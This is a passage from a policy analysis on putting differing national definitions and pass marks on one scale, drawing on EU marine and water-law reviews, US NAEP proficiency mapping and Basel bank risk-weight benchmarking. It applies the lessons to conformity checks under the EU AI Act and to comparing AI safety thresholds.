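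Other countries used terms that nobody could measure. Denmark's definitions of biodiversity and food webs relied on words such as "maintained" and "safeguard" without specifying them. Its biodiversity definition also singled out the harbour porpoise but left out birds and fish. The reviewers credited Denmark for taking the same approach in the North Sea and the Baltic, but they judged the approach inadequate overall because, without thresholds, nobody could tell whether Denmark had reached good status.

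The question about targets revealed a different fault in Denmark's papers. Its definition of good status for litter mentioned invasive species that spread on floating rubbish, but none of its targets dealt with them. Many of Estonia's and Cyprus's targets merely restated the goal, without indicating what either country would do to reach it.

Some countries took the state of the sea in 2012 as their reference point without checking whether that state was acceptable. A country with a badly damaged seabed could then meet its goal by not damaging it further. Countries also chose the size of their assessment areas, which ranged from under 100 square kilometres to over 100,000, with no apparent relation to conditions in the water. When a country averages its results over a very large area, one polluted bay may barely affect them.

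### What the grades left open

The review was better at finding vague definitions than lax ones. For fish, the reviewers could compare a country's limit with the maximum sustainable yield. For underwater noise they had no such benchmark, and could check little more than whether a definition was precise enough to use. A footnote in the staff document warns that an "adequate" definition does not automatically describe the quality the sea needs.

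The same would happen with the melanoma detectors. Country B's 95% rule would do well on the question about measurability because it is specific, quantified and easy to check, even though it lets through the system that is worse on difficult moles. To find that fault, a reviewer would have to ask whether the test covers difficult cases, or compare the result with an outside benchmark such as dermatologists' performance.

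The grades also did not decide whether a country had broken the law. Article 12 requires the Commission to tell each country whether its reports are consistent with the directive and to give "guidance on any modifications it considers necessary". The Commission presented its assessment mainly as guidance and a snapshot of progress, and did not ask countries to start again. However, it began legal procedures over missing reports, including Poland's. A government could therefore face legal action sooner for sending no report than for sending one that copied the directive, although the Commission kept the option of further procedures.

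The consultants relied on what the countries sent them, which often ran to hundreds or thousands of pages in the national language. They did not measure anything themselves, and after the initial check for gaps they did not ask governments to confirm their findings. The Commission accepted that poor reporting might have led to wrong grades. In Estonia's case, it was unclear whether the key document was the government's final position or a research institute's proposal.

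Timing weakened the review further. National reports were due in October 2012, but only eight countries had sent theirs by then, and the Commission published its assessment in February 2014. Monitoring programmes, the next step, were due five months later. The Commission foresaw that countries would carry the faults in their definitions into the new programmes, but it had no power to move the deadline. It asked countries to correct the definitions as soon as possible, and by 2018 at the latest.

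The European Commission's next review carried those faults forward. *Commission Staff Working Document* (2017) examined whether each country's monitoring was sufficient to track progress towards good status as that country had defined it. The Commission acknowledged that the result depended partly on how ambitious the definition was.

In 2014, for example, the reviewers graded Belgium's litter definition inadequate because nobody could use it to assess whether the sea had reached good status. In 2017 litter was one of only three topics, out of thirteen categories, on which they found Belgium's planned monitoring sufficient. Belgium may simply have planned good litter surveys, and the reviewers noted that the surveys followed the regional convention's guidelines. But "sufficient" here meant sufficient to check progress towards a goal that the Commission had already found too vague to check,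 so anyone who read only the 2017 review would have missed the weak definition.

### Did the definitions converge?

The Commission responded mainly by giving countries less choice. In 2017 it replaced the 2010 criteria with a more detailed decision on what to assess for each topic, over what area and by which criteria. The decision takes thresholds from existing EU law where it can and otherwise requires countries to agree on them at EU or regional level. Countries then updated their assessments, definitions and targets in a second round of reporting in 2018.

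The new decision made the definitions more alike in structure, since every country now has to work from the same criteria, but it is less clear whether they became equally strict. *Commission's assessment of the Member States' programmes of measures* (2025) does not settle the question, because it reviews what countries plan to do about pollution, overfishing and other pressures, not how they define good status. Only five countries met the March 2022 reporting deadline, and because of late reports the European Commission could assess only 17 of the 22 coastal states, too few for a full comparison within each sea.

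The best evidence of convergence comes from beach litter, where Belgium's definition had failed in 2014. The Baltic countries now judge their beaches against a threshold of 20 items of litter per 100 metres, and 11 of the 16 parts of the Baltic that they assessed exceeded it. Because countries collected comparable data, the Commission could also estimate that beach litter across the EU fell by 29% between 2015 and 2021. It attributes the fall only partly to measures under the marine directive, and cites other causes including strong public support and the EU's plastics policy.

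Europe's seas as a whole did not reach good status by 2020. That doesn't prove the definitions were to blame, since the Commission also points to decades of overfishing and pollution and a warming climate. But after the 2014 review, most countries had six years left to reach a goal they had not yet defined in a measurable way.

### What the AI Act evaluates

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. As adopted in 2024, the article also requires a report by August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether to add high-risk areas, extend the transparency duties or strengthen supervision. In these reports, the Commission must pay particular attention to the resources of national authorities, the penalties that countries have applied, the standards and common specifications adopted so far,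 and the number of companies entering the market.

The Commission must also evaluate its AI Office by August 2028, the Act as a whole by August 2029, and enforcement by August 2031. National authorities must provide information when the Commission asks for it.

Most of these duties concern the law and the bodies that run it, whereas the marine reviewers examined the definitions. The table applies their questions to Article 112 and to related checks elsewhere in the Act.

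| Marine reviewers' question | What the AI Act provides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Is every topic covered? | A regular look at which standards and common specifications exist | Whether a provider's own solution covers every duty |
| Is the definition specific and measurable? | The Commission's check of each standard before citation | Pass marks that providers choose |
| Does it fit the neighbours' definitions? | Information on each country's resources and penalties | What each authority accepts as "appropriate" |
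| Is there a baseline? | A count of companies entering the market | Error rates before the duties apply |
| Do the targets follow? | Each provider must test against thresholds suited to the system's purpose | A comparison across providers |
| Does it use existing limits? | The Commission's check of standards against the law | A check of pass marks against limits already in use, such as clinical guidelines |

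Harmonised standards get the most thorough review, and the Commission's checklist for them comes close to the marine review's test of measurability. But this review is less independent than the marine one, in which the Commission judged definitions that governments had written. For AI standards, it would have to find fault with texts it had ordered and approved itself.

The largest gap is that the AI Act does not require anyone to send in the definitions. Under the marine directive, every country had to notify the Commission of its definition of good status, so the reviewers had definitions to read. A national authority that decides what accuracy is "appropriate" for a recruitment tool has no such duty. The provider records its pass mark in technical documentation, which it keeps for assessors and inspectors. Article 112 lets the Commission ask the authorities for information but does not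 require it to ask for their definitions.

The Act provides two partial substitutes. For most of the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, providers must register their systems in an EU database and upload the instructions for use, which contain the declared accuracy. From these, a reviewer could compare the accuracy claimed for recruitment tools in different countries, but not the pass marks their makers set. The registration duty does not cover a melanoma app that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

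The AI Office receives the full safety frameworks of general-purpose model developers that sign the code of practice, so it could assess those frameworks against all six marine questions without any change in the law. Outside researchers have already scored companies' published frameworks in a similar way.

The August 2028 report could also come too early to find a weak definition. Under the 2024 Act, the Commission would have had two years of experience with the listed high-risk uses by then, and a year with high-risk products. Because the duties now start later, it would have only eight months with the listed uses and none with products. It could count fines and staff, but it would have few decisions on accuracy to compare. The marine reviewers graded the written definitions before countries had acted on them, so they did not have to wait for such experience.

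The same approach could work for AI. A reviewer could ask the makers of every melanoma detector on the market for their metric, test set and pass mark. The reviewer could check coverage by seeing whether the test set includes difficult moles and dark skin, and measurability by seeing whether a promise of "high accuracy" comes with a number. Comparing products would reveal any maker whose pass mark is far below the rest. The reviewer could also read the risk assessment to check that a company that names missed cancers as its main danger sets a minimum for recall.

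Judging whether the pass marks are strict enough would be harder. For melanoma, a reviewer could compare them with how well dermatologists perform. A tool that ranks job applicants has no equally obvious benchmark, because nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have performed. For such uses, a review would probably resemble the one on underwater noise, where the reviewers could identify vague definitions but had little basis for calling a precise one too weak.

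## How can different national definitions be put on one scale?

The EU has worked on this problem longest in its water law. The Water Framework Directive of 2000 requires rivers, lakes and coastal waters to reach at least "good ecological status" by 2027 at the latest, but each country judges its waters with its own method. The countries then make their pass marks comparable in a process called intercalibration.

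In a typical method, biologists collect insect larvae, snails and worms from a riverbed, calculate an index from the species they find, and divide it by the value they would expect in a nearly undisturbed river of the same type. The result, called an ecological quality ratio, runs from about 0 for a ruined river to about 1 for a natural one. Each country divides this scale into five classes: high, good, moderate, poor and bad. A river below the boundary between good and moderate does not meet the directive's goal.

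For invertebrates in one type of Alpine river, the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/721* (2024) gives France a pass mark of 0.354, Austria, Germany and Slovenia 0.60, and Italy 0.73. A French river that scores 0.40 is therefore in good status, while an Italian river that scores 0.70 is not. These countries have completed every step of the comparison, but their pass marks still differ because their biologists calculate the ratio differently, so the pass marks alone can't show which country is stricter.

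The EU first tried to compare countries through examples. Each country nominated sites it judged to be on the boundaries of good status, and by 2005 a register listed about 1,500 of them in 27 countries. Poikane and colleagues explain that the register was of limited use because the groups lacked biological data, finished national methods and statistics for comparing boundaries. A list of rivers that France considers just good enough doesn't help a German biologist much unless both countries have scored the same rivers.

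### From national scores to a common pass mark

Willby and Birk (2010), in *Definition of comparability criteria for setting class boundaries*, set out a procedure for the second round of comparisons. The procedure is easiest to follow where every country can apply its method to the same sites, and they advise against using it with fewer than 20 to 25.

The countries first adjust for natural differences. Ireland has few fish species even in unspoiled rivers, so a method designed for Sweden's more species-rich waters might rate Irish rivers too low. Each country therefore nominates benchmark sites with a similar, low level of human pressure, such as rivers with 20 to 50 micrograms of orthophosphate per litre. It has to choose them by physical and chemical criteria, because a country with a lax method would set the benchmark too low if it could nominate the rivers it already rates as high.

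Each country then scores every country's benchmark sites and takes the median score for each country. It divides its score for any site by its median for the country where the site lies. In Willby and Birk's example, country B's method gives a river in country A a score of 0.65 and a river at home a score of 0.54. B's median is 0.80 at A's benchmark sites and 0.78 at its own, so the adjusted scores are 0.81 and 0.69. Countries that skip this step risk changing their pass marks more than they need to.

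The statisticians now compare each country with all the others. For country A, they plot A's adjusted score for each site against the average score that the other countries give the same site, and fit a straight line to the points. They then use the line to convert A's pass mark into the score that the other countries would, on average, give a river that only just passes in A. They leave A out of the average because A's scores would otherwise appear on both sides of the comparison and exaggerate the agreement.

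If a country's pass mark is 0.60 on the adjusted scale and its line is y = 0.9x − 0.06, its pass mark on the common scale is 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.06 = 0.48.

The guideline is the mean of all the converted pass marks. In Willby and Birk's illustration with seven countries, A to G, the guideline is 0.57, and the 95% confidence limits of that mean are 0.52 and 0.62. Five countries have pass marks within this range and keep them. A's is above it and G's is below it, so under the procedure A lowers its pass mark and G raises its own.

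To find how much a country would have to raise its pass mark, the statisticians rearrange the equation to x = (y − c) / m. If G were the country with the pass mark of 0.48, it would have to raise its own figure from 0.60 to about 0.64 to reach the edge of the band, and to 0.70 to match the guideline. Multiplying the new figure by the country's median at its own benchmark sites converts it back to an ordinary national score.

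A method has to meet some conditions before its pass mark counts. Its scores must have a highly significant relationship with the other countries' scores, and the slope should lie between 0.5 and 1.5. If the slope were near zero, the others' scores would barely change as A's rose from bad to high, so A's pass mark would convert to almost the same value wherever A set it. Willby and Birk also strongly recommend improving any method whose line explains less than 30% of the variation. If a country has had a chance to revise its method and its scores still do not correlate significantly with the others', the group excludes it on the grounds that it is assessing rivers in a fundamentally different way.

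Some countries collect such different samples that they cannot score each other's sites. Each can calculate a shared index from its own data, alongside its national score, and that index can serve as the common scale.

### Equally strict, but do they agree?

Two countries can be equally strict on average and still disagree about many rivers. Willby and Birk measure agreement on individual cases with kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

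Suppose two countries each pass 80% of the same rivers. If both assigned passes at random, they would still agree on 68% of the rivers, because both would pass 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 84%, they have gained 16 of the 32 percentage points available above chance, so kappa is 0.5 (16/32). A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A generalised version of kappa handles more than two countries.

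In a separate illustration, Willby and Birk have five methods sort 300 cases into "good or better" and "below good".

| Pass marks | Kappa (each ±0.03) |
|---|---|
| Each country's original | 0.47 |
| Two outliers moved inside the band | 0.52 |
| All countries moved to the guideline | 0.55 |

Changing two countries' pass marks raises the result from 0.47 to 0.52, more than half of the possible gain to 0.55. Because the margins around 0.52 and 0.55 overlap, Willby and Birk conclude that further changes would bring only a trivial improvement, so the other three countries can keep their pass marks. But the margins around 0.47 and 0.52 also overlap slightly, so by the same test it is uncertain whether changing the first two achieved much.

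Even in the best case, kappa stays at 0.55 because the methods disagree. One may react to fertiliser and another to the shape of the riverbank, and changing the pass marks won't make them rank rivers alike. Willby and Birk suggest an absolute minimum kappa of 0.4. They expect most exercises to miss 0.7, the usual threshold for very good agreement, because reaching it would take correlations of at least 0.9 between every pair of methods.

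Kappa also depends on which cases are compared. If most of the rivers in the data are badly polluted, every country fails them, and overall agreement looks higher than agreement on the borderline rivers. Regulators would similarly overestimate their agreement on borderline AI systems if most of the systems they compared were clear failures.

### The rule that the EU adopted

The confidence band was a proposal, and the EU's official guidance of 2011 adopted a simpler rule. As Poikane and colleagues describe it, each country's pass mark must lie within a quarter of a class of the mean of all the countries. If the "good" class is 0.20 wide on the common scale, a pass mark may differ from the mean by at most 0.05.

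The simpler rule's limit of a quarter of a class stays the same however many countries take part, whereas the band narrows as more join because it is based on the confidence limits of a mean. With seven countries, the band reaches about 0.9 standard deviations either side of the mean, but with 25 it would reach only about 0.4. Most of the 25 would then probably fall outside it, even if their pass marks were no more spread out than those of the seven.

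Under both versions, only lax countries have to change their pass marks. Willby and Birk say that a country above the band does not have to lower its pass mark, and they call the final kappa hypothetical until such countries have decided whether to do so. Birk, Willby and colleagues (2015), in *Procedure to fit new or updated classification methods*, confirm that countries may be stricter than the quarter-class limit. Two countries can therefore be more than half a class apart if one chooses to be strict.

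Birk, Willby and colleagues wrote their manual for countries that join late or change their method. A latecomer compares its pass mark with the mean from the completed exercise, which stays fixed. This prevents a late group of lax countries from lowering the standard, but it also means that the early participants set the level for everyone. A country that revises its method converts its old pass mark into the new method's units, and must go through the full comparison only if the new pass mark is laxer. A panel of experts reviews the result before a working group of the member states approves it.

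### What four rounds achieved

The first round ended in 2008 with limited results. By 2013, hundreds of scientists in more than 50 working groups had brought 230 methods from 28 countries through the process. But *Intercalibrating classifications of ecological status* (Birk, Willby and colleagues, 2013) reported that the countries had completed fewer than half of the comparisons the directive required. The main reason was that many countries still had no method to compare.

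The Commission published the results of a third round in 2018 and a fourth in February 2024, 24 years after the directive. The 2024 decision still lists separately the methods that the regional groups could not compare, because the countries had no water type in common, looked at different kinds of pollution or damage, or assessed rivers on different principles. Countries must use the pass marks for these methods too. The Commission considers them consistent with the directive's definitions, but nobody has shown how strict they are compared with neighbouring countries' pass marks.

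Poikane and colleagues think that countries could have avoided most of the obstacles by adopting common methods at the start. Some had good reasons for their own methods, such as different climates and kinds of pollution, while others did not want to change what they had done before the directive. Countries had also defined 2,646 national types of water body that were only vaguely linked to the types used in the comparison. By 2014, it was unclear how many of Europe's rivers and lakes the results covered.

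### One national test for fifty states

US states also set their own pass marks for schoolchildren. Federal law requires each state to test pupils in reading and mathematics and report how many are "proficient", but each state decides what counts as proficient. The federal National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) compares these standards using the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test that samples of fourth and eighth graders in every state take, scored on a scale from 0 to 500.

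NCES matches percentages instead of fitting lines. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026) gives the example of a state where 70% of pupils meet the state's standard. NCES looks up the NAEP score that the top 70% of pupils in that state reached, which is 241, and treats it as the equivalent of the state's pass mark. A high pass rate alone doesn't show that a standard is lenient, because the state might have unusually strong pupils. If it did, the top 70% would also reach a higher NAEP score, and NCES would rate the state's standard as stricter.

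NCES does the matching school by school and then combines the results. According to the technical notes in its *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2026), NCES checks how well the result reproduces individual schools' pass rates. If the mapping error accounts for more than half of the total variation, NCES flags the figure as too unreliable to use without further evidence. This check serves a similar purpose to the conditions on the regression lines in water law, since results from two tests of different skills will not match closely.

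The February 2026 report uses results from 2022. It gives the distance in NAEP points between the strictest and laxest state standards, counting only states with data for all three years.

| Test | 2013 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 reading | 76 | 38 | 49 |
| Grade 4 mathematics | 49 | 38 | 33 |
| Grade 8 reading | 65 | 52 | 49 |
| Grade 8 mathematics | 53 | 45 | 52 |

In fourth-grade reading, Virginia's pass mark was equivalent to 193 points on the NAEP scale, while those of Massachusetts and Rhode Island were equivalent to 242. That gap was wider than the one between NAEP's own "Basic" (208) and "Proficient" (238) levels. Still, state standards had risen a good deal. In 2013, 26 of 48 states set their fourth-grade reading standard below NAEP Basic, and in 2022 only two did.

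Nobody used the mapping to order the states to do this, and NCES declines to judge whether any state's standard is good. Publishing the comparison may have put pressure on the laxest states, but many of them also replaced their tests in those years, and the two causes can't be separated using these figures.

Small differences between states' equivalent scores are weak evidence that their standards differ. In 2022, seven states gave the same reading test with the same pass mark, yet their equivalent scores ranged from 221 in Idaho to 228 in Vermont. NCES attributes such gaps to differences in teaching, random sampling variation, and differences between what NAEP and the state tests cover.

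The labels can also mislead. The District of Columbia's and North Carolina's standards for fourth-grade reading both came out at 233, but NCES placed only the District's at the Proficient level. NCES assigns each state the highest level within its estimate's margin of error, and the District's margin was wide enough to reach the Proficient cutoff of 238, so the less certain estimate got the higher label. A regulator that applied the same rule to AI developers would reward them for testing on small samples.

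In NCES's preliminary results for 2024, only Massachusetts and Rhode Island had fourth-grade reading standards at the Proficient level, down from six states in 2022. Another 46 were at Basic and three were below it. To produce these results quickly, NCES used statewide pass rates instead of matching school by school. Last time, the results for 11 states changed between the preliminary and official reports, so the official report may show a smaller drop.

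### How Oklahoma's pass mark moved

In 2017 Oklahoma aligned its pass marks with NAEP, and the share of pupils it called proficient fell by half or more, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Oklahoma State Narrative*. By 2022 its fourth-grade reading standard was equivalent to 240 points on the NAEP scale, the strictest in the country after those of Massachusetts and Rhode Island.

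In 2024 Oklahoma's education department drew up lower pass marks with committees of teachers, and a state commission approved them in July. KOSU's *Stricter scoring causes major drop in Oklahoma math, reading test results* (2025) reports that the department then published that year's results without announcing the change. Families saw what looked like a leap in achievement. FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* reports that between 2022 and 2024 the share of fourth-graders who were proficient in reading rose by 24 percentage points on the state test but fell on NAEP, the national test.

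KGOU (2024) reported that the news outlet Oklahoma Voice uncovered the new pass marks through an open records request. In 2025 the commission voted unanimously to restore the old ones, according to News From The States. The share of third-graders counted as proficient in reading then fell from 51% to 27%. In *Understanding Oklahoma’s 2025 Assessment Results* (2025), the Oklahoma Office of Educational Quality and Accountability told districts that the fall reflected stricter standards, not weaker pupils. In the 2025–26 school year, 27% of pupils were proficient across reading, mathematics and science, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma school report cards show ongoing academic struggle, some bright spots* (2026).

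The Oklahoma State Department of Education objected, attributing the reversal to a misunderstanding of the regulatory framework (*OSTP GRADES 3-8 SCORES DELAYED*, 2025). An independent evaluation by Davis-Becker, Buckendahl and colleagues gives each side some support. *Oklahoma 2024 Standard Setting Evaluation Report* found the method of setting the 2024 pass marks acceptable. But the commission, which by law determines the pass marks, saw only the final results, and nobody appeared to have decided whether the state still wanted to match NAEP. The department had also gone ahead with new pass marks although its technical advisers thought they might not be necessary. Its reasons remain unclear because several participants did not answer the evaluators or cited nondisclosure agreements.

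Davis-Becker and colleagues also stress that there are no "true" pass marks. Comparison with NAEP could show that Oklahoma had lowered its standard, but not that the old standard was the right one.

The federal mapping also failed to catch the change in time. NCES published its official figures for 2022 in February 2026, and its preliminary figures for 2024 also came out after Oklahoma had reversed its decision. The preliminary figures do show the change, with Oklahoma's standards mapping to Basic on all four tests, whereas two had mapped to Proficient in 2022. A common scale is useful for studying trends even when its results arrive two to four years late, but reporters found this change sooner through a records request.

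FutureEd notes that New York and Wisconsin also lowered their pass marks and then announced better results, although New York's proficiency rates fell on half of the 2024 NAEP tests and Wisconsin's fell on most of them.

### The average may be wrong

NAEP gives reviewers a benchmark that the states did not write. Intercalibration bases its benchmark on the countries' own average judgement, so it is only as good as that judgement, which often amounted to dividing the scale into equal steps.

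The earlier example of countries A, B and C, each testing AI mole detectors on its own photographs, shows how misleading an average can be. If every system gets 99% of the clear photographs right, each country's pass mark can be converted into the lowest accuracy on difficult photographs that still lets a system pass.

| Country | Pass mark | Difficult photographs in the test | Lowest passing accuracy on difficult photographs |
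|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | half | 81% |
| B | 95% | one in ten | 59% |
| C | 99% | none | 0% |

On the common scale, the countries rank in the reverse order of their pass marks. That ranking is useful, but the mean of the converted pass marks is only about 47%. Tossing a coin would do better, since the system only has to choose between "refer" and "do not refer". If C moved up to the mean, the three countries would be more alike, but patients with difficult moles would still have no real protection.

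Willby and Birk's conditions would probably exclude C from the average. C's test contains no difficult photographs, so its scores would not change with A's and B's as systems got better or worse at such photographs. The mean of A and B alone is 70%, which is an improvement but still isn't based on anyone's judgement about how many melanomas a detector may miss.

Averaging also lets lax countries lower the guideline together. In a group of seven, a single country that lowers its converted pass mark by 0.07 before the comparison lowers the guideline by only 0.01. If four countries do the same, the guideline falls by 0.04, which may bring a country that was just too lax within the limit. This can happen without coordination, since governments that all want to spare their farmers or builders will favor lower pass marks.

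Regulators can guard against this by tying the common pass mark to something outside the group. For water, Poikane and colleagues favour boundaries based on visible changes in the ecosystem, such as when a lake becomes prone to harmful algal blooms. The official guidance also called for each regional group to describe in words what a river in good status looks like, but very few did. A town that has to pay for the clean-up might be persuaded by "no more algal blooms in summer", but raising a ratio from 0.57 to 0.71 means little to it. The pass mark for melanoma detectors can be tied to dermatologists' performance, but frontier AI developers have no comparably good reference point for judging how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

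Letting countries stay strict works for a water directive, because one country's cleaner rivers do no harm to its neighbours, but it is harder for AI because the AI Act's full harmonisation leaves little room for stricter countries. An authority in A that insisted on 81% would keep a product off its market that B had accepted under the same wording. European regulators would therefore have to loosen strict authorities' requirements as well as tighten lax ones, and any error in the average would then reduce the protection that patients in A already had.

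### What AI regulators would have to collect

To copy intercalibration, regulators would need shared cases, meaning AI systems that several authorities or companies have each judged with their own methods. At present, a German authority and an Irish one may never examine the same recruitment tool. Willby and Birk's minimum of 20 to 25 cases would be hard to reach for many products. The cases also have to range from poor to excellent, but makers will mostly submit systems they expect to pass. Water scientists faced a similar shortage, and Willby and Birk let them build artificial cases from existing samples. A testing agency could do something similar by deliberately weakening a few detectors, for example by training them on fewer photographs of dark skin.

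The shared cases would also need a reference population. The NAEP mapping works because NCES can compare the same schools' results on both tests. For mole photographs, the equivalent would be one collection with an agreed mix of skin tones, ages and difficult moles. Regulators could then tell whether a detector scored lower in one country because its standard was stricter or because its patients were harder to diagnose. For dangerous capabilities, the benchmark could be a set of openly available models that every developer can run. Someone other than the developers would have to choose the models, for the same reason that a country may not pick its benchmark rivers by its own ratings. Openly available models tend to be weaker than the best private ones, so the common scale would be least reliable at the dangerous end, where regulators need it most.

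Finally, each authority or company would have to report scores. If an inspector records only that a detector's accuracy is "appropriate", nobody can fit a line through the results, because a detector that barely passed looks the same as one that passed easily. Regulators could still match percentages, as NCES does. If an authority approves 70% of the recruitment tools it examines, regulators could give every tool it examined the same test and find the score that the top 70% reach. But if an authority examines only five tools in a year, changing one decision would move its approval rate by 20 percentage points.

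Frontier safety frameworks are further from meeting these conditions. A reviewer could ask Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose biological-weapons thresholds differ in wording, to run their evaluations on the same 25 models and report a number for each model. If the companies' numbers rose and fell together, the reviewer could work out the capability level that would trigger each company's threshold, and which company would act last. If they did not, no conversion would be possible, and the companies would have to agree on what to measure before anyone could compare their thresholds. In water law, countries built some 300 methods before they seriously tried to link them, and some are still not on the common scale. AI developers have written far fewer, so a common measurement would be easier to introduce now.

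## What does giving everyone the same test case show?

When every implementer assesses the same case, any difference between their answers must come from their methods or the rules they work under. Biologists have done this by scoring the same rivers with different national methods, and bank supervisors ran a detailed exercise of this kind in 2013.

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, so that the owners absorb losses before depositors do. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes the international standards, which tie the amount of capital to risk. A loan of €100 million with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50 million of "risk-weighted assets". The bank needs capital of at least 8% of that, or €4 million, plus some buffers.

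Under the standardised approach, the rules set the weights. Large banks may use their own models instead if supervisors approve. These banks estimate the probability that a borrower will default and the share of the loan they would then lose, and a formula turns the estimates into a weight. Lower estimates reduce the capital a bank needs, so it has a reason to be optimistic.

In June 2012 the average risk weight at 67 large banks ranged from 11% to 62%, according to the Basel Committee's *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013). A bank's average might be low because its loans are safe or because its model is lax. The Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation to differences in what the banks held. To study the rest, it asked banks to rate the same borrowers.

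### Thirty-two banks rate the same borrowers

The exercise covered 32 banks from 13 jurisdictions. Each received a list of governments, banks and large companies and reported its estimate of each one's probability of default. Banks with the more advanced type of model also reported the share of a loan they would lose if the borrower defaulted, in most cases for an ordinary unsecured loan. The loans were hypothetical, but a bank could answer only for borrowers to which it had real exposure, so it had to report estimates it already used to calculate its capital.

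| Borrowers | Number on the list | Average share of the banks' exposures covered | Spread of risk weights between banks (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 46 | 44% | 110% |
| Banks | 77 | 32% | 43% |
| Large companies | 1,287 | 10% | 22% |

The Committee took the median risk weight for each borrower as the benchmark and measured each bank's deviation from it. It then calculated how the deviations affected the capital ratio, which is capital divided by risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has 10 units of capital and 100 of risk-weighted assets, 40 of which come from these three groups of borrowers. If its weights for them are on average 20% below the benchmark, using the benchmark weights would raise the 40 to 50 and the total to 110, and the capital ratio would fall from 10% to 9.1%.

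On this measure, 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one percentage point of a 10% ratio. The largest changes would have been a fall of 2.2 points at one bank and a rise of 1.8 at another. These figures assume that each bank deviates only on the three groups, which made up about 40% of the banks' credit-risk-weighted assets. The effect would be much larger if banks deviated as much on mortgages and other loans. The Committee urged caution about assuming this, because a bank that was strict on one group was not always strict on another.

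The banks largely agreed on which of two borrowers was riskier but disagreed about how risky each one was. They estimated what share of a loan they would lose if the borrower defaulted, and for many governments the middle half of these estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. The risk weight is proportional to this estimate, so a bank that expects to lose 50% needs twice as much capital as one that expects to lose 25%, if both consider default equally likely. When the Committee replaced every bank's estimate with the median, the spread of risk weights for governments fell by about 70%.

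Much of the disagreement had innocent causes. Governments and large companies rarely default, so banks had few losses to learn from. Supervisors visited 12 of the banks and found that some outliers had relied on expert judgement or had applied data on medium-sized firms to very large ones. National rules also differed. For household loans and public bodies, supervisors could count a borrower as in default after 90 days without payment or wait up to 180, and about half of the jurisdictions had used that freedom.

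Agreement on ranking would be enough for a hospital choosing the better of two melanoma detectors, but a regulator that sets a pass mark needs agreement on absolute levels, and the banks disagreed on those.

### Checking outcomes and limiting the discount

Lending to households and small firms is mostly local, so few of these borrowers would appear on the books of several large banks. For these loans, the Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) compared the estimates of 35 banks with actual outcomes. Averaged across the banks, estimated default probabilities matched actual default rates reasonably well, while loss estimates matched less well. Individual banks' estimates differed much more from the outcomes, partly because of local circumstances.

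A separate comparison covered 37 banks' estimates of how much borrowers would owe at default. The banks' practices varied widely, and some estimates lacked empirical support. The Basel Committee also found that banks had used data on one type of loan to support estimates for an unrelated type.

In its 2017 reforms, the Basel Committee limited how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Under this output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. The Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* gives the example of a bank with risk-weighted assets of 76 under its own models and 140 under the standardised approaches. The bank must use 72.5% of 140, or 101.5. At the 8% minimum, it needs 8.1 units of capital, compared with 6.1 under its own models and 11.2 under the standardised approaches.

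A bank at the floor gains nothing from a more optimistic model. But the floor applies to the total, so it may not correct a very low estimate for one type of loan. In the Committee's example, the bank's models give one class of loans a figure of 5, compared with 32 under the standardised approach. If the bank's other figures added up to 100, its total of 105 would be above the floor and it could keep the 5.

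AI regulators could copy the idea by letting a provider test a melanoma detector on its own photographs, while limiting how far the declared error rate may fall below the detector's error rate on a common set. If the detector misses 10% of melanomas in the common set, a floor of 72.5% would stop the provider from declaring a miss rate below 7.25%. The common set would have to include difficult moles, because an easy set would produce a low miss rate and therefore a low floor.

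The Basel Committee also reviews whether each jurisdiction has put the international standards into its own rules. Its *Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) tells reviewers to compare the texts line by line and states that the purpose is not to judge how well the rules work. Choices that the standards leave to national discretion do not affect the assessment. A jurisdiction could therefore do well in such a review even if its banks gave very different answers for the same borrower. Exercises comparing bank outcomes take place only as needed, and the Committee's *RCAP Thematic assessments* explains that jurisdictions must first fully implement the latest reforms.

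### Honest difference or self-interest?

Giving everyone the same test case shows that their definitions differ, but not why. To look for self-serving definitions, reviewers can check whether the deviations favour whoever wrote the definition, and whether they grow when that party has more to gain. For example, a bank that is short of capital benefits from every optimistic estimate, whereas honest errors should fall in both directions and have little to do with how badly a bank needs capital.

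In the 2013 results, only two banks would have lost more than one percentage point under the benchmark, so eight of the ten outliers were stricter than the median. This is evidence against widespread gaming, at least for these borrowers. But the benchmark was the banks' own median, so it could not reveal optimism that they all shared. Compared with the standardised approach, the banks' own models gave lower average risk weights for loans to companies and other banks at all but two participants, but higher ones for governments at 20 participants.

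The exercise did not test whether banks with less capital made more optimistic estimates. Three economic studies examined this with other data and found evidence of self-interest.

- Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, used syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk for the same loan, and the link with capital was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. It also held when they compared each bank with itself over time, which makes it less likely that weak banks simply had a different style of modelling.
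- Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, examined trading. Banks report the daily loss that they expect to exceed only rarely, and the researchers counted how often actual losses exceeded it. After a bank's capital fell, it had more such days in the following quarter. The effect was larger at banks with bigger trading operations.
- Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied loans by German banks that were moving to their own models. The banks' estimates understated actual defaults, especially at banks with more to gain. Banks also charged higher interest on loans under the new models, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than their reported figures implied.

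The syndicate study compares banks' estimates for the same borrower, but the borrower's true risk is unknown. The other two studies check estimates against later events but cannot compare all the banks on the same case. None of the three shows that a particular bank's low estimate was dishonest, because the pattern appears only across many loans or trading days.

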